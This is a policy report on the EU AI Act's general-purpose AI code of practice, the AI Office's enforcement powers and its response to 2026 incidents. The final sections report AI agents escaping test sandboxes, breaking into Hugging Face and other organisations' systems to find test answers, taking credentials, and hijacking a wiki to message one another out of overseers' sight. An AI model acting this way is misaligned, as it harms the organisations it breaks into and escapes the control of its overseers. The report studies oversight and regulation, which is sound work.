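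The Ada Lovelace Institute expected JTC 21 to produce standards about procedures and documentation. EN 18286, a quality management standard, fits that expectation, though the drafts on bias and datasets could still turn out differently. The institute suggested that the Commission use its power to write "common specifications", technical rules that it adopts itself, for the questions of safety and rights that the standards leave open. A new benchmarking institute could supply more substantive tests. Officials would then make the political choices, and voters would know who was responsible. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short of the law.

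## Codes of practice: how the EU's code for general-purpose AI was written and what it asks

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk uses of AI but not on general-purpose models. Standards for those models could hardly have been ready in time. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and its duties for general-purpose models applied a year later, whereas JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, took about three years from the Commission's request to publish its first standard. Article 56 of the Act instead provides for a code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) describes the code as a possible "bridge" until harmonised standards exist.

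### What a signature changes

Signing the code changes only how a provider shows that it meets its legal duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories may rely on the code, and the Commission focuses on checking that they follow it. A provider that doesn't sign must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are enough, for instance in a "gap analysis" comparing them with the code's measures. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

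These benefits are weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. The second draft said that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the law.

A company can withdraw its signature at any time. It can also leave out a chapter, but it then loses the benefit of signing for that chapter's duties. The AI Office has promised to review the code at least every two years, and signatories will decide whether to sign an updated version.

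### Thirteen experts and 1,400 participants

The AI Office invited participants in July 2024, and nearly 1,000 people attended an online opening session on 30 September. The office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. They led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. The criteria for selecting them included having no financial interest in the outcome. By the end, the European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

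The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took comments on each. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties applied. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code was adequate. As with NIST's framework, participants could comment on the text but not block it, because the chairs decided what went in.

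Developers attended the working groups like everyone else, but the chairs also held special workshops for them because they were the companies that would have to follow the code. The first took place on 23 October 2024, before the first draft was released, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The Commission promised the other participants "high-level" minutes.

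### How the text changed

The first draft of the code named six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The second draft narrowed this to illegal discrimination and gave the example of a model that many organisations use to make important decisions about people. The third draft removed discrimination from the list of risks that every provider must assess. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group CDT, objected that the AI Act's recitals name harmful bias and discrimination as risks of these models.

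The final text did not restore discrimination to the risks that every provider must assess. It mentions non-discrimination and privacy only among the examples that providers should consider when they look for further risks. A provider must always assess whether its model could help hackers, but it needs to assess discrimination in depth only if it decides that the model poses a systemic risk of this kind.

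Participants disagreed about the rule on outside testers. The chairs wrote in the second draft that developers feared "a de facto pre-approval regime" and thought there were too few qualified testers, while other participants wanted mandatory tests before release. The chairs responded by specifying when a company needs an external assessment and stating that the company may disagree with the assessors' recommendations. Industry bodies still called the third draft's version "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

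The final code nevertheless makes external evaluation the default, with two exemptions. A company is exempt if its model is no more dangerous than another that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The European think tank interface had asked for nearly the same rule, with an exemption only after a four-week search.

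The final text also lost some of the second draft's precision. The draft had proposed performance indicators, such as the percentage of identified risks for which the company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%, but the final safety chapter has none. Whistleblower protection, which had been a separate commitment, became one item in a list of signs of a healthy risk culture.

### Three chapters

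The transparency chapter applies to all providers of general-purpose models, except for free and open-source models without systemic risk. Signatories fill in a standard form for each model with details such as its licence, technical specifications, intended uses and datasets, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. Under the copyright chapter, they adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and give rightsholders a way to submit complaints.

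The safety and security chapter is the longest and applies only to models with systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text with a statement from the chairs, who wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. They warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

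### One model, from plan to incident report

Suppose that Alder, the invented developer whose agent deleted a clinic's files, is training a model called Rowan. It is Alder's first model above the threshold and is very good at writing software. Alder notifies the Commission on 4 January 2027 and plans to release Rowan on 3 May. The dates and test results are also invented.

Alder first needs a safety plan, which the code calls a Safety and Security Framework. Alder must finalize the plan within four weeks of the notification, by 1 February, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days after that. The plan sets out how Alder will assess risks, what level of risk it will accept and which safeguards it will add as models become more capable. Alder must also estimate in the plan when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far.

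**Identifying risks.** Alder has to look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Whatever it finds, it must assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes an attack or accident easier to cause, or worse
- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model
- cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale
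- harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers

For each risk, Alder writes scenarios. One of them is that criminals with little training use Rowan to break into hospital networks.

**Analysing the risks.** Alder collects information from outside the company, such as records of past attacks, and then tests Rowan. The tests must be at least "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond best practice. Testers should be able to draw out as much of Rowan's ability as the criminals in the scenario could, and should use a version with as few safeguards as possible. They must also guard against the model deliberately doing badly. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Alder's team and an outside firm run the tests, and Rowan completes 46 of 100 practice break-ins.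 Alder then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, using either a number or a word such as "moderate".

**Deciding what is acceptable.** Alder's plan divides the cyber risk into tiers. The code requires tiers to be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the current model has not reached. Alder's second tier starts at 50 break-ins out of 100 and its third at 80. Rowan seems to be below both, but the code also requires a safety margin, because testers may have missed something and models improve after release. Alder's margin is ten points, so Alder treats Rowan as a tier-two model.

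**Applying safeguards.** Alder may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, and under its plan, a tier-two model's risks are acceptable only with safeguards. It trains Rowan to refuse requests for help with break-ins, filters what users type and offers the full hacking abilities only to vetted security firms. It must also protect Rowan's weights from theft, including by a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attempt. (A model weaker than one anybody can already download is exempt from the security rules.) Alder then repeats the assessment. If the risk were still unacceptable, it would have to add more safeguards or keep Rowan off the market.

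The code is stricter here than the AI RMF, under which Alder could have accepted the risk in a memo that no official would read. Under the code, Alder has to set measurable limits, stick to them and justify them to a regulator. But Alder still chose the 50 and the ten points, and a rival could choose 70 and five. Under the second draft, tiers were to be on a scale comparable across companies "where possible", but the final chapter omits that. The AI Office can compare the plans it receives and challenge a company whose limits look lax, but it can't cite a numerical limit from the code.

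**Reporting to the AI Office.** By 3 May, Alder sends the office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. The report also includes the results of all relevant tests, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, and any available reports from the outside testers. Alder doesn't have to wait for an answer before releasing Rowan. If the office considers Alder to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, with an interim version in the meantime, so officials could receive the complete evidence three weeks after the public gets the model. While Rowan remains one of Alder's most capable models, Alder normally updates the report at least every six months.

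The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm, and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The code asks for a report even if the company only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm.

| What the model led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
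| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

On 14 June, Alder learns that criminals used Rowan to break into a hospital's network. It must report the incident by 19 June, or by 16 June if the attack has irreversibly damaged the hospital's operations. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. California's narrower law might not require a report of this incident. Because the European deadline runs from when a company learns of an incident, a company could postpone it by not looking for misuse. This is presumably why the code tells signatories to check police reports, the press and social media.

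Two commitments concern the company itself. Alder must say who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who monitors the work and who checks that all this is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published in October, adds a detailed checklist for assigning these responsibilities. Alder must also keep technical documents for at least ten years. It must publish summaries of its plan and Model Report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so outsiders may see much less than the AI Office does.

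### Who signed

The Commission's first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies (Kroet, 2025). By April 2026 it had 28. In September 2026 it had 21, after losing eight names and gaining one (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The list gives no reasons for the departures. None of the eight, which include Lawise and Virtuo Turing, is a frontier developer, so the change matters little for systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were still listed.

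Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. When it announced its decision, it objected to the copyright provisions as overreach. It now has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign at all. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created "legal uncertainties" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed either. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) argues that companies like Meta will have a real reason to sign only if the AI Office visibly examines non-signatories more closely.

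Signatories also belong to a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. It first met on 30 January 2026, according to *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

### Do signatories follow it?

No public study seems to have measured signatories' safety plans directly against the code. The closest is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the published plans of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, and many commitments were too vague for readers to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

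This evidence about the code is indirect because the criteria are different, the 12 companies are not the same group as the signatories, and a plan that is vague in public may be more precise in the unredacted copy the AI Office receives. Still, the code requires measurable tiers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio also chairs, found that companies' safety plans typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds. It also found that outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow their plans, partly because there are no standardised audits.

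The companies and the Commission give a more favourable account. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its practices align with the code. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* reports that most of the relevant providers have signed and "are implementing" the code, and that the AI Office has held technical discussions with them since 2025 to improve their practices. Outsiders cannot use either account to check a particular commitment. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These requests may produce better evidence if the office publishes what it learns.

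### Too weak, or more than the law allows?

Critics say developers used their access to the chairs to weaken the code. The drafts partly support this. The performance indicators were dropped, discrimination was taken off the compulsory list, and the chairs said they had changed the rule on external assessment to address developers' concerns.

The chairs acknowledge "difficult trade-offs" but call the result the best framework of its kind in the world. They are hardly neutral, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. The final rule on outside testers is close to what interface wanted, which is hard to explain if developers were dictating the text. The criticism is strongest on fundamental rights, because the Act names discrimination among its examples of systemic risk. There is an argument for the narrower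 list, since the Act also ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities, and an ordinary model can discriminate.

Meta makes the opposite objection, that the code asks for more than the Act does. External evaluation is probably its best example, because the Act's recitals allow internal or external testing, while the code normally expects both. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The Commission replies that the code imposes no obligations, since a provider can always comply with the Act in another way.

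That reply is legally correct, but it understates the pressure on companies to follow the code. If a company that refuses to sign has to compare its own measures with the code's, the code becomes the standard by which every provider is judged. But the Act requires providers to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks without saying how, so any usable guidance would have to add detail. Meta can still test its objection by using only internal evaluators and arguing that this satisfies the Act. If the Commission disagreed and fined Meta, the EU's courts could decide.

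## Supervision with powers to inspect and fine: the EU AI Office

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents and inspect models, and the Commission can require changes to a model, take it off the European market and fine its provider.

### The office and the bodies around it

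The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. The Act, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, defines the office as a "function" of the Commission, and any reference to the office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. According to the European Commission, the office has units for robotics and for innovation, as well as for AI safety and for regulation and compliance. It therefore promotes European AI as well as regulating it. CAISI also combines these roles, but in a different form.

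Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, as the law firm Freshfields explains. Christoph contrasts this with the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce at different speeds. The AI Office also supervises AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those that EU institutions use.

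| Body | Members | What it can set in motion |
|---|---|---|
| AI Board | Representatives of the member states | Nothing alone, but the office must consult it before evaluating a model |
| Scientific Panel | 60 independent experts | An alert that can lead to an evaluation; a request for information |
| Advisory Forum | Companies, civil society groups and other outsiders | Nothing; it gives advice |
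| National authorities | Regulators in each member state | Their own cases against AI systems; requests for information about the models inside them |

The Scientific Panel has the most influence over investigations of models. It can send the office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk, or ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. The Commission may decline to act on either, and the AI Board's opinion on a planned evaluation does not bind the office, so no outside body can force the Commission to investigate a developer.

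The Advisory Forum is further from enforcement. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the forum's members elected two co-chairs in November, one from the digital rights group CDT Europe to represent non-commercial views and one from the Portuguese AI company Starkdata to represent commercial views.

National authorities depend on the office when a problem lies in a model that they do not supervise. If a Spanish regulator examining a bank's loan assistant cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, the 2024 text of *Article 75* lets it ask the AI Office, which must supply the relevant information within 30 days. Many member states were slow to set up their side of the system. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

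### The compute threshold

The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times that threshold, the model is presumed to pose systemic risk and its provider has extra duties.

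Engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each a little shorter than an average English word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

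Suppose that Rowan, the model from the invented company Alder, has 200 billion parameters and that Alder trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (200 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^25

Rowan is therefore above the European threshold. A model of its size would reach that threshold after about 8.3 trillion tokens of training, and California's threshold of 10^26 after about 83 trillion. The formula covers only the main training run, but the Act counts cumulative computation, so Alder must also include the computation used in later training, such as practice on programming problems, which can be substantial.

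The threshold creates a presumption that can be wrong in either direction. Alder must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that Rowan has crossed or will cross the threshold, but it may argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

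Some models are outside the rules for now. Those on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) argues that this exclusion leaves it unclear whether the duties apply to a model that does damage during internal tests.

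### From a question to a withdrawal

The Commission's online guide gives the current text of the Act article by article. Article 91 covers requests for information, Article 92 evaluations, Article 93 required measures and Article 101 fines. Before taking any of the first three steps, the AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

If the office doubted Alder's report that Rowan completed only 46 of 100 practice break-ins, it would normally start by requesting information. The Commission can ask for the documents that Alder has to keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance, which here would include the logs of the failed attempts. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for wrong or misleading answers. Alder's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but Alder remains responsible for what they write.

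If the logs are inconclusive, the office can evaluate Rowan directly. It may do this to check compliance when its information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out how far this access extends. Officials can ask for access to Rowan's weights, its source code and the servers it runs on, and for the ability to inspect and alter the system's state while they use it. They can have every level of access that Alder's employees have. UK AISI and CAISI, by contrast, get only the access a developer agrees to give them.

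The Commission can also make Alder stop logging what the testers do, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. Otherwise, Alder could read the test questions and train its next model on them.

The Commission may have outside experts run the tests. When it judges their independence, it must consider any shared owners, managers or staff, and any contracts with Alder or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. Alder can object to an expert but cannot veto one. If the Commission applies the rule on contracts strictly, it may struggle to find experts, because many firms that can test frontier models work for the companies that make them.

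If the Commission's testers got Rowan to complete 74 of the 100 break-ins, adding the ten-point safety margin in Alder's own plan would give 84, above the 80 where the plan's third tier begins. Rowan would then need stronger safeguards than Alder gave it.

The Commission can now require Alder to reduce the risk. It can tell any provider to meet the basic duties on documentation and copyright without testing anything, but under Article 93 it can require measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". An office that never evaluates a model would therefore give up this power too. Alder could also offer its own remedy, such as restricting Rowan's hacking features to vetted security firms. Christoph explains that the Commission can make such commitments legally binding and end the matter there, much as it does in competition cases.

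If that is not enough, the Commission can require Alder to restrict Rowan's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply by cutting off European customers. Recalling an open-weight model would be nearly impossible, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep their copy.

These steps could take months, so the July regulation includes a faster route. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, which neither UK AISI nor CAISI can do. The Commission wrote this rule under its authority to set procedures for evaluations and fines, so a company it blocked might argue in court that the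 rule goes beyond the Act.

### The fine

The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence. It first opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages excluding annexes. It can see the documents cited in the findings, with secrets removed. Normally only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the rest of the file unredacted, since it may contain a rival's secrets. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these procedural rules enter into force on 10 August 2026.

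The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that another set of draft rules would list six such steps.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher:

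| Yearly turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

A company with less than €500 million in turnover can therefore lose a larger share of its revenue than a larger company can. Freshfields notes that the calculation uses the whole group's turnover, so a parent company cannot lower the maximum fine by releasing models through a small subsidiary. Actual fines could be much smaller than these maximums, but a possible €600 million fine is still a much greater threat than the $1 million per violation that California can seek.

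The same maximum fine applies to a provider that ignores a formal request, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The law sets no lower maximum for these offences, although Christoph gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. A lower maximum would have let a developer with something serious to hide save money by refusing to cooperate.

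### The first formal requests

For a year before August 2026, the AI Office relied on technical discussions with providers. The European Commission described these discussions as its "first tool of choice" and said they would continue and might intensify once it had formal powers.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates the first formal requests to Monday 24 August 2026 and reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, supports this date. In it, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. This rules out 29 August, the date some accounts give. Huxiu reports that she confirmed the requests on the 29th, which probably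 explains the confusion. By 1 September the news had spread widely, as in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

In response to the requests, some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect those models, and the buildings that house them, from theft by people or an AI. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said not every provider had received a request, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

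On copyright, the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies that had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions. Euractiv reports that a company that ignores a first request can expect a second, and risks a fine if it doesn't answer that one.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any fines, required measures or model evaluations under Article 92. It has continued to ask questions, including a further round to OpenAI and Anthropic in November about safety incidents. An open letter that Uuk summarised on 24 November urged the EU to follow these questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market, which suggests that none of these had happened yet.

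The AI Office's four months without a fine are not surprising. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of that law's main duties taking effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, but did not issue its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, until December 2025. It would be more worrying if the AI Office had evaluated no models by the summer of 2027, since it can start an evaluation without a finding of guilt and while other inquiries continue.

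### Checking what developers declare

The open letter came from three policy groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell. They objected that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

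Much depends on what Alder reports. It calculates its own training compute, notifies the Commission, runs or commissions the tests and writes the report explaining why Rowan's risks are acceptable. If it had reported 8 trillion training tokens instead of 15 trillion, its total would have been 9.6 × 10^24, just under the threshold, and the duties on systemic risk would not have applied unless the Commission designated the model. Officials with access to Rowan's weights could count its parameters but not its training tokens. To check the token count, they would need training records or the bills for computer time, which should be nearly twice as high for 15 trillion tokens as for 8 trillion.

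Many regulators rely on self-declaration. Tax authorities audit only some returns, which works when people believe they could be audited and would face a serious penalty for cheating. The AI Act's penalties are severe enough, but their effect depends on the chance of being caught. If a developer with €20 billion in turnover thought that chance was 2%, its expected fine would be at most €12 million, or about five hours of revenue. Delaying a major model by a month could cost far more. A few evaluations that developers knew about would deter them more than higher fines would.

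The AI Office has some ways to learn of a false declaration without waiting for the developer to admit it. It has opened three channels, which the European Commission promises to treat confidentially:

- a complaint tool, where any person or company can report suspected breaches by providers of the AI systems that the office supervises
- a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models
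- a channel for "downstream providers", the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model

The whistleblower tool is the most likely to expose a false token count, since Alder's engineers would know the real one. Companies that build on a model are more likely to notice missing documents. A European bank that builds its loan assistant on Rowan could complain if Alder refused to explain the model's limits. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets such companies report a breach of any duty for these models, including those on systemic risk. If their complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear them before it closes the case without a fine.

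Checking test results is different, because somebody competent has to repeat the tests. The office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as lead scientific adviser to support its testing and evaluation. The European Commission says the office has also sought contractors for technical help with AI safety, including evaluations of agents. Agence Europe counts 40 safety staff among the office's 140 employees, so the office could probably evaluate only a few models a year in any depth.

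That shortage is also part of the argument for dialogue before sanctions. The Commission says the talks clarify questions and help providers improve their practices. A developer's engineers may explain a doubtful result in an afternoon, while a formal case involves deadlines, lawyers and arguments about secrecy. Developers may also speak more freely about a weakness if they don't expect to be fined for it. Government testing gives the Commission's view some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic fixed flaws reported by UK AISI and CAISI even though they faced no threat of punishment.

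The office's record on copyright is less encouraging. Publishing a summary of training data is one of the Act's simpler duties, and developers have a template to fill in. Yet a year after the duty took effect, many had published only sketchy information or none. Informal questions did not fix this, and the Commission sent more than 30 formal requests. Many of the recipients may not be frontier developers, and the talks about systemic risk may have gone better. But voluntary disclosure has fallen short there too. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office sent the two companies formal requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

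Dialogue also leaves outsiders with nothing to examine. If Alder privately promised the office that it would tighten Rowan's safeguards, its customers and competitors would not know what it had promised or whether it had done it. Binding commitments under Article 93 would be a reasonable middle course. The Commission could still reach an agreement without a long case, and if it published the terms, Alder's staff and customers could report a breach.

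## How the bodies responded when AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026

On 16 July 2026, seventeen days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system that had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not know whose system it was. It had already reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

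### Four break-ins

The agents belonged to OpenAI. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that they ran on its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and on a more capable research model. It later added that it had never meant to release the research model. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. They also used accounts on four other online services.

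OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. According to this account, one of its teams had noticed in late May that an agent was reaching the internet and using an unapproved message board. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know what this meant, and the tests resumed. By 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The company says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It had similar monitoring at the time but did not run it on these tests.

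After reading OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of those runs a Claude model had entered the real systems of one of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that supplied the test environment. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

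The earliest of these three incidents dates from April, and Anthropic found all of them on 24 July. The two organisations it had contacted by 30 July had not noticed anything. Because apparently nobody knew about the incidents for about three months, no public body could have responded during that time.

### What the AI Office knew

Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, accused Europe of responding with "silence" (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 30 July 2026).

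The next day, Commission officials gave reporters a different account. They said both companies had informed them privately before going public and would send more information, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. OpenAI identified its agents as the intruders on 20 July and announced this on 21 July, so the Commission can have had little more than a day's notice. The break-in had been public since 16 July. Anthropic had more time to give notice, since it published six days after finding its incidents. If the code of practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applied, Anthropic's report was due on 29 July, but the officials did not say when Anthropic told them. In both cases, the officials relied on the company to tell them.

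The office had no power to demand more until 2 August. Later that month it sent its first formal requests to several developers, and these were not limited to the incidents. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The office also spent weeks on documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered, but found them insufficient. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after the attacks. That was ten weeks after officials first discussed the incidents publicly.

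In November the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Four months after the first disclosures, the office apparently still had no reliable count of the incidents.

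On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

A staff shortage may explain some of the delay. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, according to Soares, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

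### Does the AI Act cover an escaped model?

The first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules, as Euronews called it, may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that nobody is sure how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test into real systems.

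OpenAI could argue that an unreleased research model did most of the damage. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a product. OpenAI says agents running on Sol copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

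Whether the exemption covers escapes matters beyond these two companies, because the code of practice tells developers to test dangerous abilities on a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. Both companies were running roughly this kind of test when their agents got out. If escapes are exempt, the EU's rules would encourage a risky test but barely cover what happens when the model escapes from it.

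A separate OpenAI case exposed a gap in the reporting rules. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers uncovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission had received an incident report by 7 September but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. The date matters because the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew of the case weeks before they said anything.

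The code's deadlines all depend on a type of harm, such as a cybersecurity breach or a death. Nobody has shown that the wiki's takeover caused measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any. A company could comply with the code and still say nothing for months about agents that had escaped its control.

### UK AISI's own rogue model

UK AISI had helped measure AI models' hacking abilities before the break-ins. OpenAI's July announcement cites the institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol are increasingly able to carry out long hacking operations.

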